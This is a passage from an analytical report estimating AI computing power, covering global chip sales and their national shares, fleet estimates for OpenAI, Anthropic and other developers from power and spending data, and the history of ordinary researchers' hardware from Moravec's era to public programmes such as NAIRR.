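The 2023 surge also explains most of the gap between the two rates for quarterly sales, because the trend that starts in 2022 includes it and the one that starts in 2024 doesn't. Missing data probably add to the gap. Figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their sales enter the longer series all at once. These companies account for about a quarter of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024 in Epoch AI's own table, though Epoch AI says they made up less than 10% of production at that point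 and considers the effect minimal. If they had also held a quarter of sales in earlier years, adding them in 2024 would raise a true growth rate of 3.0 to about 3.3.

For estimates for years after 2023, 2.5 is the better rate for sales, though it may already be slightly too high. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

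### The average stock over a year

The formula for annual compute needs the average number of chips over the year. If the stock grows at a constant percentage rate, its size after a fraction t of the year is

stock(t) = start × e^(kt), where k = ln(end ÷ start)

Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the average:

average = start × (e^k − 1) / k = (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

The last step uses the fact that start × e^k equals the stock at the end of the year. How far the year-end figure and the simple midpoint overstate the average depends on how fast the stock grows:

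| Growth during the year | Error from the year-end figure | Error from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 18% | 1% |
| 2 times | 39% | 4% |
| 3 times | 65% | 10% |
| 4.5 times | 93% | 18% |

Worldwide cumulative sales averaged (20 − 6.7) / ln 3, or about 12.1 million H100e, over 2025. If installation takes one quarter, the average number in operation was 9.2 million; if it takes two, it was 7.0 million. At FP16 peak speed, 9.2 million H100e could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, before any correction for utilization. Using the year-end sales total of 20 million, though it is accurate, would give 6.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than twice as much.

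### Where the chips are

Sales accounts are a poor guide to where chips end up, so Epoch AI uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to estimate each country's share. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Of the roughly 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026, that is about 22 million for the United States and 3 million for China.

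The method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so analysts can follow most of the world's supply from one place (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The US share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its average chip is only a little more than half as powerful as the world average. 何 attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

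Customs records can also mislead, because they track goods across borders and a chip may cross several before it reaches a data center. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that the United States has a surplus in chip trade with South Korea, one of the world's most important chip makers.

Smuggled chips may be missing from the count or listed under the wrong country. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though the two countries might also have classified some of the same goods differently. At $35,000 per chip, a typical price for an H100 with its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about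 90,000 H100s. That is around 3% of China's estimated total, so this route alone would hardly change the national shares.

Remote use is harder to account for. Epoch AI notes that US export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries' data centers. Customs records assign those chips to the country where they are installed, so China's 10% share could understate how much computing power its researchers can use.

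## Estimating what one AI company has for research

The best evidence of how much computing power OpenAI or Anthropic can use is electrical power capacity. Sales and customs records help show who bought AI chips and where the chips went, but not what these two companies can use, because both rent nearly all their chips. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its power capacity for several years, so its 2025 figures make the clearest worked example.

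### From electrical power to chips

OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into H100e, divide it by the power each chip needs and multiply by the chip's relative speed:

H100e = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × overhead) × H100e per chip

IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw, without cooling. Server power per chip is the power of a complete server divided by the number of AI chips in it. The overhead covers other computing equipment, such as network switches. With Epoch AI's median overhead of 1.14, Nvidia's main chips compare as follows:

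| Chip | Server power per chip | With overhead | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 watts | 926 watts | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 watts | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | 690 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 1,833 watts | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 1,210 |

If OpenAI had used only H100s at the end of 2024, its 600 megawatts would have powered about 413,000 of them. Epoch AI's estimate is slightly lower, the equivalent of 386,000 H100s, because the fleet still included some A100s.

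By the end of 2025 the fleet also included Blackwell chips. OpenAI doesn't publish the mix, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, after a delay of about one quarter for installation. The result is about 1.48 Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for every Blackwell chip. The average chip in such a fleet needs 1,710 watts and counts as 1.62 H100e:

number of chips = 1.9 × 10⁹ watts / 1,710 watts ≈ 1.11 million

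computing power = 1.11 million × 1.62 ≈ 1.80 million H100e

This shortcut leaves out the A100s. Epoch AI's full model includes them and gives 1.74 million.

In each of the two years, OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled, but its computing power grew about fourfold because newer chips do more computing per watt. Its chips provided about 640 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2024 and 920 a year later. Applying the 2024 ratio to the 2025 electrical power would give only 1.2 million H100e.

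The two largest uncertainties are the chip mix and what OpenAI meant by capacity. The 1.3 gigawatts that OpenAI added in 2025 could run 0.9 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, or 1.6 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's capacity figures are IT power. If they also include cooling and other losses, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and at a factor of 1.7 OpenAI would have had only about 1.1 million H100e.

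Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models in its own products, which may take up to a quarter as much computing power again. OpenAI's figures probably exclude this computing power, and an estimate of research compute should too, because OpenAI can't move those chips to research.

### Checking the result against cloud spending

OpenAI's fleet averaged about 900,000 H100e over 2025, and reports of the company's cloud spending offer a check on this. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year. At $2 per H100e-hour, this pays for

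16.3 × 10⁹ / (2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 930,000 H100e

on average, only 3% more than the estimate from power. The close match is partly luck, since it depends on the price. At $1.70, the typical price of a new one-year H100 contract in October 2025, the same money would pay for 1.09 million. OpenAI had signed many of its contracts earlier, when prices were higher, and the bill may cover more than chips, so $2 is a reasonable guess.

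The match is much worse for 2024. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion that year, enough to pay for an average of 330,000 H100e at the mid-2024 price of $2.35 per H100e-hour. The estimate from the power figures is only 214,000. Rounding could explain part of the gap, because a disclosed 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Epoch AI relies on the power figures for both years, since a spending model also requires a guess about how quickly the monthly bill rose during the year.

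### OpenAI's research compute in 2025

OpenAI used roughly half its compute for R&D and half for serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The R&D compute cost about $8 billion. The company's total R&D expenses were about $19 billion, but these include salaries and other costs, so treating all of it as compute would more than double the estimate.

Half of the average fleet is 450,000 H100e. Research work, including idle time, uses perhaps 20% of the chips' FP16 peak, which gives

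R&D compute = 450,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.20 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is enough for about a dozen training runs the size of GPT-4.5's.

Utilization is the most uncertain input, with a plausible range of 5% to 35%. The estimate of the fleet's size could be wrong by about 30% either way, and R&D's share might be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Combining these as independent errors gives a range of about 0.7 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which better power data would hardly narrow.

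Shortcuts can easily push an estimate outside this range. Someone who used the year-end fleet, assigned all of it to research and assumed one-third utilization would get 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than six times the central estimate.

### How much of R&D goes to final training runs

AI developers use most of their R&D compute for work other than training the models they release, such as running small-scale experiments, generating training data, and training models they abandon. Denain and Wu compared R&D spending with the cost of final training runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

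| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' total R&D spending from the companies' listing documents. They matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development some months before release. They then estimated the number of operations needed to train each model and converted it to dollars. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

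OpenAI's total comes from press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so part of it was a projection. Epoch AI describes three items in those reports: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research, which OpenAI had spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Assuming two years, Epoch AI doubled the research item to $2 billion and added the training item to get $5 billion for R&D. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to 8%.

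The share of MiniMax's R&D total that went to final training runs depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower limit because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind those models.

Data from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that final runs take a minority of R&D spending at companies of very different sizes. A company that follows the leaders might spend a larger share on final runs, because it can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide error bars, we can't tell whether the pattern holds in general.

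These are shares of spending, and final runs' shares of operations are probably higher. If final runs reach 35% utilization and other research reaches 20%, OpenAI's 9.6% share of spending corresponds to about 16% of its R&D operations.

### Why adding up published models gives too little

Adding up the training compute that databases list for a company's released AI models underestimates its research compute. OpenAI's releases from spring 2024 to spring 2025 show by how much. The estimates below are geometric midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, except for GPT-4.5, whose figure is based on its estimated chip-hours, assuming one-third utilization.

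| Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Sora Turbo, a video generator | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Reasoning models and updates of GPT-4o | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | about 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

At $2 per chip-hour and 20% utilization, OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D spending would have bought 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times the total for the published models. The power figures imply a smaller fleet for 2024, and the R&D share of it could have performed about 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times that total. Adding up published models therefore understates OpenAI's research compute by a factor of roughly four to seven.

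Multiplying every company's published total by such a factor would not reliably correct it. R&D spending was about ten times the cost of final runs at OpenAI but only four times at MiniMax. The published total also depends heavily on the release schedule. GPT-4.5 accounts for about 85% of OpenAI's total, so if the company had cancelled that release, its apparent research compute would have fallen by that much even though its researchers had done the same work.

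Companies sometimes cancel a model's release, as Meta did with Llama 4 Behemoth. Leading developers have also disclosed less about their training runs since early 2025, which makes recent totals even less complete.

### Five developers compared

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for four other American developers. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that the intervals come from simulations and that some of the inputs involve guesswork. The figures are in thousands of H100e and include computing power used for both research and serving users.

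| Developer | End of 2024 (90% interval) | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | 4.0 times |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 615 (551–700) | 3.0 times |

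SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are at two sites that its parent company, SpaceX, has described in financial filings. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest, with upper ends more than 2.5 times the lower ends. Outsiders know fairly well how many chips Google and Meta have in total, but not how each company divides them.

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Its chief financial officer said that around half of its machine learning compute served Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and sells software to businesses. DeepMind's models use part of that half, because Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, DeepMind's main model. They also use part of the other half, along with search, advertising and Google's many other products. Epoch AI's calculation is

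DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 46%

The 35% and 57% are largely guesses, with ranges of 20–60% and 40–80%. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of Google's compute. Adding the compute that serves Gemini to consumers could bring DeepMind to half of the total, even before counting business customers. If Google Cloud takes the other half, that would leave almost nothing for advertising and search, so at least one of the two claims is probably somewhat off.

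Outside AI research, the main use of Meta's chips is the software that chooses posts and advertisements. These recommendation systems are also large neural networks, and they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that they used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI puts the AI lab's share at 33–80%, a range it calls "pretty rough". Even with a perfect count of chips, it would be unclear how to classify some work, since a new training method may improve both a chatbot and an advertising system.

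The estimate for Anthropic has a different weakness. Its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with 980 for the rest of the fleet. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's, although its power at the end of the year was about 74% of OpenAI's. The spending and power figures could both be right if Anthropic paid less per H100e-hour. Its fleet averaged about 560,000 H100e over the year, which implies a price of $1.38 per H100e-hour. That is plausible for a company that mostly rents Amazon's and Google's own chips, but someone who estimated the fleet from spending and assumed a price of $2 would have underestimated it by nearly a third.

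If installation takes one quarter, the five developers together had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million in operation worldwide. If it takes two quarters, the world total falls to 12 million. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta also fall, since they depend on the same delay, and the five developers' combined share rises to about 47%. Epoch AI likewise concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest serves smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

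Their share is growing, however. The five fleets grew 4.2-fold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled.

### What the 2026 disclosures add

Anthropic first published audited figures when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). According to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. For all of 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that $4.1 billion went to R&D and $2.7 billion to serving customers, which puts R&D at 60%. It is therefore not safe to assume that other companies divide their spending evenly, as OpenAI did in 2025.

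If two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was for R&D, the company spent about $6 billion on research compute in those six months. At $2 per H100e-hour and 20% utilization, that comes to 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same method gives 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the company's research in all of 2025. The true figure for the first half of 2026 may be higher, because at $2 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's total compute spending would cover an average of only 1.03 million H100e, fewer than it probably had at the start of the year. At the $1.38 per H100e-hour it apparently paid in 2025, the research total would be 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

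Spending has continued to rise. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $2 per H100e-hour, this pays for an average of 2.9 million H100e. If R&D again gets half, OpenAI's research compute for 2026 will be about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the 2025 figure.

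These conversions are less reliable than the one for 2025 because some of the new contracts are expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, starting in October 2026. If they are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100e, at about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Converting that rent at $2 per H100e-hour would overstate the number of H100e more than twofold.

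Such deals also make it easier to count chips twice. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. By mid-2026 SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites, but only about 1.1 million were left for SpaceXAI to use. Anyone adding up developers' compute should subtract the rented chips from the owner's total.

### When researchers use the models themselves

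Dividing compute between R&D and inference worked well enough when customers did most of the inference, but research staff now also use a lot of it through AI agents that write code and start and monitor experiments. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

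Median use of agents in the research department, which OpenAI measured by the amount of text the agents produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Epoch AI found in October that researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace, median spending would have risen from $600 a day in mid-August to about $2,400 in mid-October.

To estimate roughly what share of OpenAI's compute spending this represents, suppose that the company has 1,000 research staff who used an average of $2,000 a day each in August. That average is well above the median because the heaviest users pull it up. The total is $2 million a day, or 1.5% of the roughly $137 million a day that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Customer prices normally exceed the cost of running the model, so the real share was probably smaller. But four more doublings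 would bring the 1.5% to nearly a quarter, if the company could supply the chips.

When research staff use AI agents, or models generate text during reinforcement learning, company accounts may list the computing under inference or under R&D. An estimate of research compute should classify it by purpose, so both uses belong in R&D. An analyst who subtracts all inference from a company's total will underestimate its research compute, and the error will grow as staff use more agents.

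The shift to agents also reduces the number of operations each chip performs. Generating text uses about 5% of a chip's FP8 peak, equivalent to 10% of an H100's FP16 peak, while research experiments use about 20% of the FP16 peak. Moving 100,000 H100e from experiments to agents would therefore halve the operations those chips perform, even though researchers presumably moved them because the agents were more useful. For 2026 and later, an estimate of research compute should give the number of H100e as well as the FLOP.

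Researchers can also redirect chips quickly. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable class of models, for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A pause on one project is therefore weak evidence that a company's total research compute has fallen. The temporary shutdown of a shared training service on 20 July had a larger effect, sharply reducing the compute used for reinforcement learning while teams adapted to new restrictions. An estimate for 2026 that uses a normal year's utilization will miss such interruptions.

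## What ordinary researchers have had, from 1960 to 2026

For much of AI's history, the typical researcher's computer improved far more slowly than the best computers. The longest record of the computers typical researchers used comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who charted the speed available to individual AI programs from the 1950s to 2000 and showed that it hardly changed for thirty of those years.

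### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec names the machines that AI laboratories typically used in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). In the table, the PDP-10's price comes from Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), and the speed for 2000 comes from *AI's Sudden Boil*, the text of a later chart.

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Similar to a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 |
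| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1994 | – | – | 30 |
| 1998 | – | – | 500 |
| 2000 | – | – | 1,000 |

Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, by Moravec's estimate. AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines. In the 1950s, the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in existence. Military funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories made do with ageing equipment. Funding improved in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it. *The big freeze* (Moravec, 1998), the caption to the original chart, describes the effect as dilution. In symbols:

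speed per machine = total hardware spending × speed per dollar ÷ number of machines

If the number of machines grows as fast as the product of spending and speed per dollar, each machine stays as slow as before.

Another cause, besides necessity, was the belief that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders and Moravec's adviser, held this view, and generations of students learned it.

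A Sun-3 ran at about the same speed as a PDP-10, but it could give a researcher more computation because many people shared a PDP-10, while a researcher could have a Sun-3 alone. If twenty people had shared a PDP-10 equally, each would have got about twenty times as many instructions a year from their own Sun-3.

The figures for the years around 1990 are rough, and could be five to ten times too low for a well-equipped laboratory. Moravec's paper also puts widely available computers at 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s, and he had a 20-MIPS workstation on his desk in 1992. Yearly doubling from 1 MIPS in 1990 would give only 4 MIPS by then. Even a tenfold rise in researchers' computing power over thirty years would be small compared with the 100,000-fold rise in computers generally.

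Predicting from the price trend alone would have greatly overestimated researchers' computing power for much of this period. A MIPS cost about $1 million in the 1970s and $1,000 in 1990. Someone who foresaw that fall exactly, and assumed that laboratories would keep buying million-dollar machines, would have predicted 1,000 MIPS for 1990, but AI programs only reached that speed ten years later. Moravec made a similar calculation in 1974. Transistors were getting a hundred times cheaper every decade, so he estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine with a trillion operations per second in about ten years. Prices kept falling, but nobody paid for the machine. The price trend became a good guide only in the 1990s, when researchers' computers stopped getting cheaper and got faster instead.

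### Chess and other exceptions

Chess programmers had much faster machines than other AI researchers did. A winning chess computer brought its maker free advertising, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel each sponsored the game at some point. Some of the fastest machines played chess during testing, before delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories.

Moravec based his figure of 3 million MIPS for IBM's Deep Blue on the 200 million positions it examined each second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position:

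2 × 10⁸ × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS

That is about 6,000 times his figure for a typical AI program of 1998. He also mentions oil exploration and intelligence work, where the returns were high enough to justify access to the largest computers. Special hardware gave speech recognition a smaller boost. In 1992, the Sphinx II system at Carnegie Mellon University ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits.

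### The median machine or the best one

Moravec argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked which researchers' hardware he meant. If progress depends on the median researcher's machine, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depends on the best machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that this machine also got no faster from 1960 to 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, which had thousands of simple processors, before 1990.

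Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer. A few laboratories received Connection Machines, but communication between the processors was slow. During a sabbatical in 1992, he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on a machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, which two workstations like the one on his desk could have matched.

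Moravec accepted that giving 1% of AI sites the equipment of the other 99% would have multiplied those sites' computing power by 100, which he equated with about seven years of progress. But he thought the political fallout would have cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's own logic, progress would still have been faster, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers gives each of them ten times as much.

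Moravec then built a small model. A researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, computing halves in price every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Each doubling of a researcher's computing power brings the necessary hardware forward by a year:

| Researchers kept | Computing per researcher | Year the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 |
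| 125 | 8 times | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 |

The model leaves out the salaries saved, which would have bought the remaining researchers up to twice as much computing again. Moravec objected to his own last row because ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years. Discoveries depend partly on luck, so a field needs many people trying. Hanson replied that the model still lacked a production function, a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Without one, nobody could say what balance between the two was best. He added that if extra workers never got less productive, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day hardware became cheap enough.

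Moravec also expected commercial research to grow in importance, perhaps because Microsoft or another company would greatly increase its researchers' computing power. Academics would then train people and fill niches. Deep learning has since moved the field much closer to this arrangement.

### The compute divide

In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance doubled to about 80% between 2019 and 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest was in mixed ownership. The shift may have been even larger, because companies publish less about their machines. The public share fell even though public machines became more powerful. El Capitan, the largest public machine in early 2025, was about 13 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as Summit, the leader in 2019.

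Who owns a machine is also an imperfect guide to who uses it, since academics can rent company machines and can't use every public one. Studies of published research give more direct evidence. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) introduced the term "compute divide" for the gap between large firms and universities outside the elite. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities had increased their participation in the major AI conferences since 2012.

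*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams produced around 81% in 2022. The largest self-supervised model by an academically led team, a protein model trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model.

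These shares describe who trains the biggest models, which few researchers in either sector attempt. The gap is narrower for everyday work. Besiroglu and colleagues also looked up the hardware in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, and found that teams with industry authors used hardware five times as powerful, on average, as academic teams did. About 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, while others had about the same as a university group, so a few very large set-ups account for much of the difference in averages.

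### Surveys of academic hardware

The difference between average and typical access is even clearer in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), which surveyed people working on natural language processing (NLP) about how many GPUs they could use. The 229 people who answered that question had about 11,200 GPUs in total, or an average of 49 each. But 62% of them had fewer than eight, and 15 people had 85.6% of the total. Multiplying the average by the number of researchers gives the right total for the group, but the average overstates most respondents' access at least sixfold.

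For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some had less usable computing power than these figures suggest, as one reported queues of two to three days and others said their clusters could not link several machines for one job. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels.

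Newer and larger studies agree on the typical number of GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Papers with usable data used a median of four GPUs and a mean of 46. Unlike Besiroglu and colleagues, Hao, Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between the hardware used in academic and industry papers, although industry dominated the highest speeds.

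Hao and colleagues also asked 229 first authors about 312 papers. For 140 papers, they could compare the number of GPUs given in the paper with the author's own count. The author reported more GPUs in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some respondents said they had run experiments that never reached the final paper. Estimates based on publications are therefore likely to be somewhat low.

The best evidence on growth comes from Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They used a language model to extract the GPUs named in 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences, then multiplied the number of GPUs by each one's peak 16-bit speed. Among papers with enough detail, the median set-up rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The latter equals four A100s, or 1.26 H100e. The yearly growth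 factor is

(1,248 / 91)^(1/5) ≈ 1.69

so the typical set-up doubled about every 16 months. This was nothing like the standstill of 1960 to 1990, but it was well below the 2.5 times a year of leading AI supercomputers. Over five years, those two rates give 14-fold and 98-fold growth.

The trend is somewhat uncertain, partly because the share of papers that named both the model and the number of their GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%, so the later papers may represent a different mix of researchers. The figures also describe only the largest set-up in each paper, not how long anyone used it. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers by hand and found that 62% didn't give enough information to work out the total computation.

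### Public machines and how researchers get time on them

Governments offer researchers time on shared machines. The main American programme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its pilot began in January 2024 and served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

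CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, measures what such a programme provides by converting every machine to its dense 16-bit speed and looking up how much of its time AI projects can have. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the federally supported machines as of January 2026, which included 1,360 chips of the H100 generation, about 900 A100s and 472 V100s. By peak 16-bit speed, these add up to roughly 1,700 H100e, not counting some slower GPUs and a few experimental systems. OpenAI had about a thousand times as much at the end of 2025.

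A researcher applies for this time with a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers read it, and a committee matches it to a machine, sometimes granting less time than requested. The researcher gets a decision within three months, setting up access takes another one to three weeks, and the project must use its time within a year. For smaller tests, a researcher can request a start-up allocation with just an online form and get a decision within two weeks.

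Many centres grant time in their own service units, which have to be converted:

GPU-hours = service units ÷ units charged per GPU-hour

An award in service units can sound much larger than it is. Dahan and colleagues give the example of a class of 150 students who each need a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks. That is 3,000 hours, or 96,000 units at the Jetstream2 machine's rate of 32 units an hour. If each student gets half an A100, the class receives about 470 H100e-hours, worth about $1,250 at 2026 rental prices.

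Running all year, 1,700 H100e provide 14.9 million H100e-hours. The pilot served about 360 teams a year, so the average allocation could have been at most 41,000 H100e-hours per team. Other programmes share the machines, and if they take half the time, the average falls to about 21,000. Large projects can get more than the average, and classes far less.

Companies also contribute. The cloud company Voltage Park announces a gift of one million H100-hours in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, enough to run 114 chips for a year. OpenAI's average fleet in 2025 provided as many chip-hours every 67 minutes. According to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026), Nvidia offered selected projects at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. Each server has eight GPUs, so the minimum offer was about 23,000 GPU-hours. Such gifts can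 stop, and in January 2026 the Nvidia, Amazon and Google cloud offers were all on pause.

In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The money pays for coordination, a common website and user support, so it shouldn't be counted as new chips. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a separate $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, which will support ten hubs at first. If the hubs spent all of that money on H100s at $35,000 each, they could buy about 2,900.

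These programmes don't reach all universities equally. Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on NSF's national machines from 2014 to 2023. The award that funds ACCESS, which allocates much of this time, ends in 2027. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* finds that the number of users and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

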